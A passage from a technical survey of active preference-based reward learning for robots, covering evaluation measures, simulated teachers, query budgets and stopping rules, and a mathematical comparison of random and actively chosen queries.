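Ties are harder to interpret, because the robot can learn from them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) counted the ties that a simulated teacher gave under different selection rules in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences. Rules based on the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than the others, yet the robots trained with those rules performed better. A high share of ties is therefore not a reliable sign of wasted effort.

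Researchers can count wrong answers exactly in a simulation, but they have no answer key for people. Repeating some questions can show whether a person's answers match, but it won't reveal a mistake that the person makes every time. Christiano and colleagues instead compared human answers with error-free simulated ones on benchmark tasks with a known reward. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. In the Atari games, human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Human error was only one possible reason for the gap. Different contractors may also have judged by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow range of situations.

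An answer that departs from the benchmark's reward can be useful. People were instructed to prefer movements in which a simulated four-legged robot was "standing upright". Their answers produced clearly better results than simulated answers did, although the benchmark's reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

### How demanding the questions feel

People can spend the same time answering questions and find the experience very different, so researchers ask them to rate how easy the questions were, as Bıyık and colleagues did. A common questionnaire for this is NASA-TLX, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in at the end of a session, so the score doesn't show which questions were tiring. Scores also depend on what people are used to, so they are hard to compare across studies.

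Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argued that choosing queries purely for the robot's benefit can make the teacher's job harder and slower, and reduce the quality of the training. They tested several strategies with 26 people and a NAO, a small humanoid robot. A hybrid strategy offered a good compromise between the robot's learning and the workload people experienced.

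Switching context is one source of workload. The robot with the mug might ask about the laptop, then about the distance to the person, then about tilt, then about the laptop again. Each question may be the most informative available, but the person has to work out afresh each time how the two routes differ. Grouping the questions by subject would make this easier, though the robot would then ask some of them later than is ideal.

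*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that informative questions can also seem arbitrary and misleading to an onlooker. For example, a person who has already made clear that a mug should stay upright may see two routes that both tilt it and conclude that the robot hasn't learned anything. Counting queries or timing answers would not reveal this misunderstanding.

### Putting a price on different kinds of question

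Counting queries is even less useful when a robot can ask for different kinds of help. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) chooses between kinds of interaction, such as demonstrations, preferences and corrections, by estimating the information gain of each on a common scale. The designer can also assign a cost to each kind. Suppose a demonstration provides 3 bits and takes 60 seconds, while a comparison provides 0.5 bits and takes 4 seconds. The demonstration provides six times as much information per request, but the comparison provides 2.5 times as much per second.

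Accounting for human effort can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum simulated a critique method in which a robot proposed a path through a grid and a simulated expert marked where the path changed between good and bad. A competing method asked for demonstrations at separate points in the grid. In grids with 48 features and eight path steps or demonstration points per round, the competing method did better per round, but the critique method did better per unit of effort.

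The reason was that they counted each mark and each demonstration as one unit, or a tenth of a unit if it repeated an earlier one. A path of eight steps needed about two marks on average, while eight new demonstrations counted as eight units. This measure leaves out the effort of watching the path and assumes that a mark takes as much work as a demonstration, which they could not confirm with a simulated expert.

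### How accurate the reward model is

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, researchers can compare the learned weights $\hat w$ with the true weights $w^*$. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\|\hat w\|\,\|w^*\|}.$$

Alignment is 1 if the learned weights are in the same proportions as the true weights and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. Multiplying all the learned weights by the same positive number doesn't change alignment, which is sensible because it doesn't change which behaviour is best either. Researchers need to know the true weights to calculate alignment, so they can generally use it only in simulations. It also doesn't work for neural networks, in which very different weights can produce the same rewards.

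Held-out log-likelihood works for any reward model and doesn't require knowing the true reward. Researchers set aside some answered queries and average the log-probabilities the model gives to the actual answers. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always predicts 0.5 gets −0.69. Among the neural models that Zhou and Biyik compared with five samples each, their own scored about −0.22, equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of 0.80. A model based on dropout scored −0.77, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. A model can score this low by being confidently wrong, since giving an actual answer a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6 to the sum being averaged.

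A perfect score is usually impossible because people are inconsistent. If a person picks the better movement 90% of the time on every pair, even a model that assigns each choice its exact probability can average only about −0.33. The score also depends on the test queries. A reward model may predict nearly all the answers to obvious test comparisons and still fail on the close decisions the robot will face.

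Calibration measures whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group the predictions by probability, find the gap between the predicted and actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Good calibration helps active querying because the robot uses these probabilities to choose questions. But if the order of the two movements is random, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions don't show which movement the person prefers.

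The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it reflects both calibration and how well the model separates likely answers from unlikely ones. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. When Zhou and Biyik tested calibration on one simulated walking task, their method had the lowest calibration error but came second on the Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its queries actively.

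### How well the robot behaves

One strategy can do better than another on alignment but worse on regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward model. Suppose the true weights are 3 for distance from the laptop and 4 for distance from the person. Strategy 1 learns the weights 4 and 3, and strategy 2 learns 0 and 1. Strategy 1 does better on alignment, with 0.96 against 0.80.

The robot might then choose between a route with one unit of distance from the laptop and a route with one unit of distance from the person. The true rewards are 3 and 4. With strategy 1 the robot picks the laptop route and has a regret of 1, while with strategy 2 it picks the better route and has none. If the laptop route offers two units instead of one, its true reward is 6, so strategy 1 has no regret and strategy 2 has a regret of 2. Regret therefore depends on the situations that researchers test, and a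 robot with a poor reward model can do well if its errors don't affect its choices in those situations.

Task success is the share of attempts in which the robot achieves its goal. Researchers can measure it on a physical robot without knowing anyone's reward function, but it is a coarse measure. A robot that delivers coffee counts as successful even if it carried the mug uncomfortably close to a person.

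For robots that learn by trial and error, Lee and colleagues use the normalized return:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{average return when training on preferences}}{\text{average return when training on the true reward}}.$$

Normalized return is the average return of the robot trained on preferences divided by that of the robot trained on the true reward, where a return is the total true reward over one attempt. If the two robots average 600 and 800, the normalized return is 0.75. The ratio only makes sense when returns are positive. With average returns of −200 and −100, it would be 2, although the robot trained on preferences did worse.

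The normalized return can also exceed 1. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, robots trained with 1,400 simulated answers per task did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

Behaviour also depends on how well the robot trains once it has a reward model. Zhou and Biyik found that reward models with clearly different log-likelihoods led to policies of similar quality. A comparison based only on returns might therefore not show that one strategy had learned more about the person's preferences. Chance also affects the results, so Lee and colleagues repeated each training run ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. This limits the influence of extreme runs, but it can also hide a method's occasional complete failures.

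### Final results and learning curves

Researchers can apply any of these measures once at the end or repeatedly as the answers come in. Suppose that two strategies produce reward models that predict the following percentages of held-out answers correctly:

| Queries | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 88 | 95 |
| Active | 50 | 75 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 88 |

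Random querying has the better final result, but active querying has the larger area under the learning curve, averaging about 80% over the session compared with 74% for random querying. Active querying also reaches 80% sooner, after about 31 queries compared with 60. However, random querying reaches 90% after about 86 queries, while active querying never does.

The right measure depends on when the person is likely to stop. The area under the curve is larger when progress comes early, which matters if people may give up at any time. For a fixed budget of 100 queries, only the final result matters. The number of queries needed to reach a threshold is the easiest to convert into human time, but researchers should choose the threshold before they see the curves.

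### Simulated teachers

Training a robot many times with human answers takes too long for most projects, so researchers often use simulated teachers. In most early work, these teachers never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues built six, starting with a perfect one and changing one thing at a time.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
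| Noisy | Picks according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to compare two segments if both have a low reward |
| Tie-giving | Calls the segments equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 once for each later step in the segment. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps therefore carry about 65% of the weight.

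The noisy teacher is wrong mostly on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher is wrong equally often on all pairs. An active rule that tends to choose close pairs will therefore get more wrong answers than random querying does with the noisy teacher, but not with the mistaken one. So the researchers' choice of teacher can make active querying look better or worse.

The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on segment length and reward scale. If one segment earns 0.1 more per step, the difference adds up to 5 over 50 steps, and the teacher picks the worse segment 0.7% of the time. Over 25 steps the difference is 2.5, and the error rate is 7.6%.

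Lee and colleagues set the threshold for the skipping and tie-giving teachers at 10% of the average reward the robot's current policy earns over a segment as long as those being compared. If that average is 30, the tie-giving teacher calls two segments equal when their rewards differ by less than 3, and the skipping teacher skips the pair when both earn less than 3. These thresholds rise as the robot improves, but the true reward function stays the same, so these teachers cannot represent a person who changes their mind about what they want after seeing more of what the robot can do.

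The simulated teachers don't model fatigue either. The mistaken teacher has the same error rate on its thousandth query as on its first, and context switches don't affect it. Lee and colleagues suggested that other researchers could combine several flaws in one teacher, but combining these six would still not add fatigue. Simulated teachers also answer immediately, so they can't be used to test whether people take longer to answer actively chosen queries than random ones.

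Simulated teachers can also use information that people don't have. Many benchmark rewards for robot movement include a penalty for large joint forces. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from their tasks because people can't see those forces in a video. A simulated teacher that answers from the full reward would factor them into every comparison.

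## How the number of queries is set

Designers usually set a query budget by taking a number from earlier work, working out how many answers a person has time to give, or letting the robot stop asking when another answer would not be worth the effort of getting it.

### Fixed budgets

Taking the number of queries from earlier work makes results easier to compare. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained simulated robot arms to do household tasks such as closing windows. For each task, they took the largest number of queries used by PEBBLE, an earlier training system, and divided it by 20. But many of the earlier numbers come from simulations, where answers take no human time. Hejna and Sadigh noted that some arm tasks had needed up to 50,000 simulated answers. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured,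 a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give that many.

A designer can instead start with the time a person has available and divide it by the time per answer. At four seconds per answer, half an hour allows 450 answers, but only if the person never has to wait. In one of Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, an expert user trained four policies in parallel for a task in which a simulated arm reaches for an unknown goal, and finished answering after about 28 minutes. If the user gave 48 answers per policy, as participants did in a related test on the same task, the total was 192 answers, and each took nearly nine seconds, including the robot's training time. At that rate, half an hour allows only about 200 answers.

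The budgets below come from both approaches. The last column shows how long a person would take at three to five seconds per answer, even where a simulated teacher gave the answers.

| Study | Task | Reward model | Who answers | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot movement | Neural networks | People | 700 | 35–58 min |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot movement | Neural networks | Simulated teacher | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 18 min–2 h |
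| Bıyık and colleagues | Driving, tossing and reaching | Weighted sum of features | People | 30 (15 for each of two rules) | 1.5–2.5 min |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated two- and four-legged walking | Neural networks | Simulated teachers | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 25 min–2.8 h |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated arm: pressing a button, sweeping an object | Neural networks | Simulated teachers | 10,000 or 20,000 | 8–28 h |
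| Hejna and Sadigh | Simulated arm: reaching for a goal | Neural networks trained on related tasks | People | 48 per policy | 2.4–4 min |
| Zhou and Biyik | Simulated walking, hand movements and mazes | Neural network | Simulated teacher | 60 | 3–5 min |

The table's figures of 2,000 answers in 2021 and 60 in 2026 come from different kinds of test, so they can't be directly compared as the number of answers a robot needed. Lee and colleagues measured whether a simulated robot had learned to walk. Zhou and Biyik mainly measured how well the reward model predicted held-out answers. They used movements from a fixed pool, so the robot didn't have to discover good movements while it was asking. Their 60 queries also came on top of an initial set of labelled pairs, although they found that the method still worked without this set.

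Bıyık and colleagues could also use a small budget because they had only a few weights to learn, whereas Lee and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 256 units. Hejna and Sadigh needed only 48 answers from a person because their network had already learned from 48,000 simulated answers about reaching for other goals.

The questions also differ between studies. Lee and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps for walking and 25 for the arm, while Hejna and Sadigh used 10 steps for reaching. In the study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants watched whole trajectories and filled in a short survey after each one, so their sessions took longer than the table suggests. Hejna and Sadigh counted skipped questions towards the query budget, but not all studies do.

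### Stopping when an answer costs more than it is worth

A fixed budget treats everyone alike, although one person's preferences may be clear after ten answers and another's still unclear after fifty. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a rule that adapts to the person. The designer gives each query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, in bits, and the robot looks for the query with the highest

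$$\text{information gain}(Q) - c(Q).$$

The robot asks the question with the highest value, meaning its information gain minus its cost, and stops when that value is negative. For example, if every question costs 0.1 bits and the best available gains are 0.71, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.08 bits as the robot learns, it asks three questions and stops before the fourth.

| Question | Best gain | Gain minus cost | Decision |
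|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.02 | Stop |

The robot asks three questions and expects to gain 1.31 bits for a total cost of 0.3 bits, or 0.1 per question. If each question cost 0.3 bits, it would stop after two, and if each cost 0.05, it would ask a fourth. The cost can also vary between questions. Bıyık and colleagues suggest basing it on how long a question takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret.

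The paper also offers a proof that stopping at this point is optimal. The proof relies on the claim that several more questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if the robot asked it now. So if even the best question isn't worth its cost now, no series of questions would be worth its total cost.

Like the paper's guarantee for greedy selection, this claim fails when each question depends on earlier answers. Suppose a person cares about only one of two objects, and the robot doesn't know which one or whether the mug should be near it or far from it. Asking which object matters yields 0.53 bits if the person answers correctly 90% of the time. A comparison about one of the objects yields 0.5 bits, because there is an even chance that the person doesn't care about that object and picks at random. If each question costs 0.6 bits, the robot stops immediately.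 But if it first asked which object matters, a comparison about the object the person named would yield 0.9 bits. The two questions together would yield 1.43 bits at a cost of 1.2, so the rule, though a sensible approximation, can stop too early.

A small candidate pool can also make the robot stop too early, because the proof assumes that it has found the best possible question.

### Who sets the cost

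The query cost expresses the person's effort in bits of information. If an answer takes four seconds and the cost is set at 0.1 bits, the designer is treating one bit as worth 40 seconds of the person's time. No experiment on the robot can show whether this is the right value. A paid contractor may be happy to continue at a setting that would annoy someone teaching a robot at home, so it makes sense to let the user adjust it, for example by choosing between a short and a thorough session.

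Bıyık and colleagues in effect chose a cost that would stop the robot when learning levelled off, and did not measure effort. They simulated 100 users and found, for each one, the point at which alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They then calculated the cost that would make the robot stop there, averaged it over the users and tested the average on 100 new simulated users.

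In all four simulated environments, the robot stopped asking questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, both when every question had the same cost and when easily interpreted questions had a lower cost. However, this test measured the same quantity that the stopping rule is designed to maximise, so it doesn't show that people would agree with the stopping point. In the study with people, every participant answered a fixed number of questions.

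Because the rule counts bits of information, the robot may also keep asking about things that don't affect its behaviour, like the apple in the earlier example. A designer could instead have the robot stop asking when further answers are unlikely to change its route.

### When the model is wrongly confident

The robot estimates information gain from its own reward models, so it can detect only the uncertainty those models represent. If the models agree on every available pair, the robot stops asking, even if they are all wrong in the same way. That could happen because they lack a feature the person cares about, such as motor noise, or because a few careless answers shifted them too far.

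Zhou and Biyik encountered a related problem when tuning their method. When they set the initial uncertainty about the network's weights high and allowed for little noise in the answers, each answer changed the model too much and made it overconfident. Its predictions on held-out queries improved over the first few answers and then got steadily worse.

Even a robot that chooses all its other questions actively can use a few randomly drawn ones to detect such a mistake, provided that it checks its predictions before learning from the answers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to its predicted answer on each of ten questions, and the person agrees with only seven. If the model's probabilities were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of seven or fewer matches, so the robot should keep learning. At five seconds per answer, this check takes less than a minute of the person's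 time.

If the model is too uncertain, the robot keeps asking questions that appear valuable but waste the person's time, so it is sensible to combine a stopping rule with a fixed maximum number of queries.

### Spreading the budget over training

If a robot asks queries while it trains, the designer also has to decide when to ask them. The first batch is usually random, because a robot that has received no answers has little basis for choosing queries. An ensemble's early disagreements mostly reflect the random weights its networks started with. Shin and colleagues tested how large this first batch should be.

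The quality of the first batch also depends on what the robot can do. An untrained robot moves aimlessly, so a person can't express much by choosing between two of its movements. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase that rewards the robot for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, this phase lasted 10,000 time steps and required no answers. Hejna and Sadigh left it out because they found it didn't help much with robot arms, which have to reach and handle particular objects.

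After that, the robot alternates between training and asking questions. For PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues set the session size for their walking robots at a tenth of the total budget, so budgets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 questions gave sessions of 50, 100 and 200. The four-legged robot trained for 30,000 steps between sessions. The arm tasks had sessions of 50 or 100 questions, only 5,000 steps apart. At a constant 100 questions per session, a budget of 20,000 takes 200 sessions, and a person would have to be available for each one.

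Larger sessions are more convenient, but like any large batch, they make active querying less effective. Zhou and Biyik instead updated the model after every answer.

The number of questions per session can stay constant or change during training. A decaying schedule puts more questions at the beginning, when the reward model has the least data and a wrong reward could lead the policy to learn bad behaviour. An increasing schedule puts more questions later, when the robot's behaviour is more interesting. This matters for tasks with several stages. As Hejna and Sadigh point out, people can't judge where a robot puts a block until it has learned to grasp one.

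Lee and colleagues compared the three schedules with the same total budget. If $t$ is the current time step and $T$ a fixed length of time, the number of questions per session was roughly proportional to

$$\text{decaying: } \frac{T}{t+T}, \qquad \text{constant: } 1, \qquad \text{increasing: } \frac{T+t}{T}.$$

The decaying schedule doubled the size of the first session and the increasing one halved it. If the constant schedule asked 100 questions, the others would therefore start with 200 and 50. (The paper defines $T$ as the length of an episode, which can't be quite right. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the four-legged robot's second session would be only 1/31 the size of its first. A $T$ closer to the length of the whole training run seems more likely.)

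Neither changing schedule brought a large gain in most environments, and Lee and colleagues concluded that both were less effective than a constant one. They ran each test ten times, but only with PEBBLE and a teacher that never made mistakes. PEBBLE's exploration phase may also have made the timing matter less by giving the robot varied movements to show from the start. Lee and colleagues suggested that a schedule that adapts to the robot's progress might do better.

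Hejna and Sadigh got a similar result with a simulated running robot that had to learn a target speed. With prior training, their method needed only about 100 queries under each schedule they tried. A constant schedule is therefore a reasonable default, though a real person's availability may matter more than either result.

### How the budget can decide a comparison

A researcher can favour random or active querying by choosing the number of queries. If it is very small, the robot has too little data to estimate its own uncertainty, so an active rule may select queries based on chance features of a few answers or of the networks' starting weights. If it is very large, random queries cover everything that matters, so active querying adds little. For example, if the pool has 60 pairs and the robot makes 60 queries without repeats, both strategies select all 60 pairs, only in a different order.

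In the invented learning curves shown earlier, active querying is 14 percentage points ahead after 40 queries, but random querying is 7 points ahead after 100.

The initial random batch can also hide a difference between the strategies. If a robot has 60 queries and draws the first 40 at random, only the last 20 can differ. If active querying halved those 20, the total would fall from 60 to 50, or by 17%. A study that left out the first 40 would report a 50% reduction.

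It is also hard to judge a budget without testing a smaller one. When Hejna and Sadigh halved their already reduced budgets, their robots did nearly as well at closing a window, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a target, so the original budgets for these tasks were larger than the robots needed. With budgets this large, two strategies could end up performing equally well even if one had learned much faster. Researchers can avoid this by testing several budgets, including one too small for either strategy to learn the task completely.

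### Using answers from related tasks

A designer can also reduce the number of queries people have to answer by first training the robot on related tasks. Hejna and Sadigh argued that this could reduce the number more than choosing better queries would. For example, a robot that has learned to open windows and drawers can use some of the same skills to open doors, such as reaching for the handle.

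Their method uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that are easy to adapt. Let $\psi$ be the starting weights, $\alpha$ the size of a training step and $L_i$ the cross-entropy loss on the answers for earlier task $i$. The program minimises

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the set of weights after one training step on task $i$. Minimising the sum therefore finds starting weights from which a single step gives good predictions on each earlier task. For a new task, the robot begins with these weights and adapts them to the person's answers. Whenever new answers arrive, it returns to the starting weights and adapts them again to all the answers so far. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

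Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten simulated arm tasks and tested it on six new ones. With a twentieth of the queries PEBBLE originally used, their method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the new tasks. PEBBLE couldn't learn a useful policy from so few queries, but it did about as well as their method when given its original number.

The saving applies only to answers about the new task. The ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, and the program generated 6,000 answers for every variation, or 1.5 million in total. A person would need at least 1,250 hours to give that many answers. The program could generate them because it knew the true reward for every earlier task. A home robot manufacturer might do this once in simulation and share the result among all its customers, but a designer without such data can't expect the same reduction.

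Prior training can also mislead a robot. In a test with human answers, training on earlier tasks had led the reward model to favour grasping a door handle before closing the door, although the robot could close it by slamming its arm into it. PEBBLE, which had no such training, made some progress on this task even though it had failed completely at closing a window. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better if a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

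This could be a particular problem for active querying. If every network in an ensemble starts with the same mistaken assumption, their predictions may match on exactly the pairs that would expose it, so active querying won't select those pairs. Random queries could still include one.

### Letting another model answer some questions

A vision-language model can also save human time by answering some of the queries. It learns from images and text, so it can estimate how well a picture of a robot matches a description such as "the door is closed". Ghosh and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings*.

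Suppose a robot can ask 700 queries and the vision-language model answers three quarters of them. The person answers the other 175, which takes 9 to 15 minutes instead of the 35 to 58 needed for all 700. But if the model gets 10% of its 525 answers wrong, the robot also learns from about 52 mistakes. These may do more harm than a tired person's occasional slips, because a model that misjudges distances from a certain camera angle will make the same error every time.

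A vision-language model may be able to detect whether the coffee has spilled, but it cannot determine how close a particular owner wants the mug to come. The robot could therefore send questions about task success to the model and questions about personal preference to the owner, or ask the owner whenever the model's answer is uncertain. The owner could also answer a random sample of the questions sent to the model, to let the designer estimate the model's error rate. Fifty such checks would take about three or four minutes.

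Sharing the queries between a person and a model complicates the comparison between random and active querying. If the robot draws pairs uniformly but sends only the difficult ones to the person, it is still actively choosing how to use the person's time. A fair comparison would use the same sharing rule for both strategies and count the person's answers separately from the model's.

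## What mathematics says about random and chosen queries

Suppose the person in the mug example cares about only two things, the mug's distance from their body and its distance from the laptop. Let $\theta$ be the weight on the first and $1-\theta$ the weight on the second. In each query, route X stays $a$ units farther from the person than route Y, but passes $b$ units closer to the laptop. The person should prefer X if $\theta a > (1-\theta) b$, which is the same as

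$$\theta > t, \qquad t = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Each query therefore has a threshold $t$, and a person who never makes mistakes reveals whether $\theta$ lies above or below it.

### Most random questions soon have known answers

At first $\theta$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the robot always picks the pair whose threshold is in the middle of the remaining interval, each answer halves the interval, and ten answers shrink it to 1/1024. If the robot draws thresholds uniformly at random, the interval's expected length after $n$ answers is $2/(n+2)$, which reaches 1/1024 after 2,046 answers.

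Random queries narrow the interval quickly at first. Ten of them leave an expected length of 1/6, which chosen queries reach in three answers by halving the interval each time. But the probability that a random threshold falls inside the remaining interval equals the interval's length, so once the length is 1/100, the robot can already predict the answers to 99 out of 100 random queries. From then on, each further halving takes one chosen query, or as many random queries as the robot has already asked.

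On average, only about 14 of the 2,046 random queries shrink the interval. A robot could therefore draw pairs at random, skip every pair whose answer it can already predict, and reach about the same precision with 14 answers, four more than with perfect halving. In this example, nearly all the benefit of active querying comes from skipping the predictable pairs, and finding the best possible question adds very little.

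### Decisive behaviour may be rare

Random queries can also be inefficient from the start. Suppose the mug comes within ten centimetres of the person in 1% of segments, and the robot most needs to learn how much the person minds this. The most direct test is a pair in which exactly one segment shows the close pass. The probability that a random pair does this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so 700 random queries contain about 14 such pairs on average. If only 0.1% of segments show the close pass, the average falls to 1.4, and about a quarter of 700-query sets contain no such pair.

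The other queries can still teach the robot about tilt or the laptop. Unlike the narrowing interval, this problem doesn't get worse as the robot learns. At 1%, random querying needs about 50 times as many queries to collect a given number of direct tests, whether they are the first ten or the next ten.

If the designer knows that close passes matter and can detect them, another remedy is to draw one segment at random from those with a close pass and one from the rest. Every query then tests the person's preference about close passes directly, without using the robot's reward model. Active querying is more useful when the designer doesn't know which behaviour to look for, but it works only if the robot's candidate reward models make different predictions about that behaviour.

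### More features mean more to learn

With more than two features, the weights form a vector $w$. If $\psi$ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories, an error-free answer reveals whether $w \cdot \psi$ is positive or negative. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restricts the weights to a ball of radius 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change any preference. The weights for which $w \cdot \psi = 0$ form a flat boundary through the centre of the ball. Each error-free answer rules out the weights on one side of this boundary.

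The problem of the narrowing interval has an exact counterpart here. If $\psi$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that the boundary passes between two weight vectors is the angle between them divided by 180°, for any number of features. An alignment of 0.95 between the learned and true weights corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so about one random query in ten could reveal the difference. At an alignment of 0.99, only about one in 22 could.

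The robot has more to learn when there are more features. Suppose each query tests one weight, and the robot needs to narrow each weight to 1/1024 of its range. Eight weights then take 80 answers if each query halves the remaining range, and roughly 16,000 if queries are chosen at random. The ratio between these totals is the same as for one weight, but with random queries the person gives eight times as many unnecessary answers.

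In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) used a similar geometry to study how many comparisons it takes to rank $n$ objects. They treated each object as a point in a $d$-dimensional space and assumed that people prefer objects closer to some unknown reference point. A flat boundary lies halfway between each pair of objects, and a person's choice between the two shows which side the reference point is on. These boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each possible ranking.

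There are only about $n^{2d}$ regions. For 1,000 objects in four dimensions this is about $10^{24}$, whereas the number of ways to order 1,000 objects has 2,568 digits. Telling $10^{24}$ equally likely rankings apart takes about 80 bits, so in principle about 80 well-chosen comparisons could be enough. An ordinary sorting method, which doesn't use the geometry, needs about 10,000 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak proved that slightly more than $d \log n$ adaptive comparisons are enough on average, up to a constant factor.

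Identifying the ranking from random comparisons takes almost all the pairs. To be certain of a ranking, one has to ask about every boundary that forms a side of its region, because the ranking across any unchecked side is still possible. A closed region in four dimensions has at least five sides. If someone has asked about a random 90% of all pairs, the chance of having covered every side is at most about 0.9⁵, or 59%. A 95% chance requires about 99% of the pairs, or about 494,000 questions for 1,000 objects.

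This comparison puts random querying at a disadvantage because it requires the exact ranking. A robot can find a good route without learning whether the 600th trajectory is better than the 601st. In the example with one unknown weight, the answers to 100 random queries narrow the interval to 2% of its original length on average.

The result also depends on knowing each object's position in the space and on error-free answers. Even then, an unfavourable case can take $n-1$ adaptive comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak also considered people who make the same mistake every time they see a pair, so asking again doesn't help. Their method for this case needs on the order of $d \log^2 n$ comparisons.

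### Noise removes most of the advantage

Real people are least consistent on exactly the questions that the halving strategy asks, where the two routes are almost equally good. With the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person chooses route X is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - t)}}.$$

Here $k$ is $a+b$ multiplied by a constant that measures how consistent the person is. We assume $k$ is the same for every pair. At $k = 50$, the person picks the better route 88% of the time when the threshold is 0.04 away from $\theta$.

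Fisher information measures how much the robot can learn about $\theta$ from an answer. It is large if a small change in $\theta$ would noticeably change the probability of the answer. For this model it equals $k^2 p(1-p)$. With enough answers, the standard error of the robot's estimate is about 1 over the square root of the total information.

The best query has its threshold at $\theta$, where $p$ is one half and the information is $k^2/4, the most any answer can provide. Answers to queries with thresholds drawn uniformly at random provide about $k$ on average, as long as $\theta$ isn't close to 0 or 1. Random querying therefore needs about $k/4$ times as many answers. The table gives the number of answers needed for a standard error of 0.01, leaving out the first few that an active robot needs to find roughly where $\theta$ is.

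| $k$ | Distance from $\theta$ at which 88% of answers are right | Chosen queries | Random queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 16 | 200 | 12.5 |

Both strategies need four times as many answers to halve the standard error, so the ratio between their answer counts stays the same, and active querying reduces the error only by a constant factor. With error-free answers, the ratio was about 200 at a precision of 1/1024 and would have kept growing with each further halving. That case corresponds to an infinite $k$, so the advantage of active querying depends heavily on how consistently people answer.

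Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, found a similar contrast for items with no features in common. When all the answer probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an algorithm that assumes the Bradley-Terry model saves at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons over one that assumes nothing about those probabilities. It can save far more when the answers are nearly certain.

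Their algorithm mixes active and random querying, though they didn't compare the two. It keeps asking about every item whose place in the ranking is still uncertain, comparing it with an item drawn uniformly at random. The number of comparisons it needs is still within logarithmic factors of the best possible. When a robot's trajectories share features, there may be more to gain from choosing both trajectories in a query, because each answer also provides evidence about trajectories the person hasn't seen.

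### Spreading information over several features

With several features, the Fisher information is a matrix, to which each answer adds one term:

$$H = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)\, \psi_i \psi_i^{\top}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. It is largest, at one quarter, when the two trajectories are equally good. Since the feature differences are also bounded, each answer can add only a limited amount of information. The errors of both strategies therefore still fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided random pairs vary in every feature.

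D-optimal design chooses the queries that maximise the determinant of $H$, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Suppose a robot has asked nine questions about the laptop and one about the person. In each question, the two routes differed only in that feature, by one unit, and were about equally good. $H$ then has diagonal entries 2.25 and 0.25, and its determinant is 0.56. Another question about the laptop would raise the determinant to 0.63, but a question about the person would raise it to 1.13, so the robot asks about the person. If it had split the first ten questions equally, the determinant would already be 1.56.

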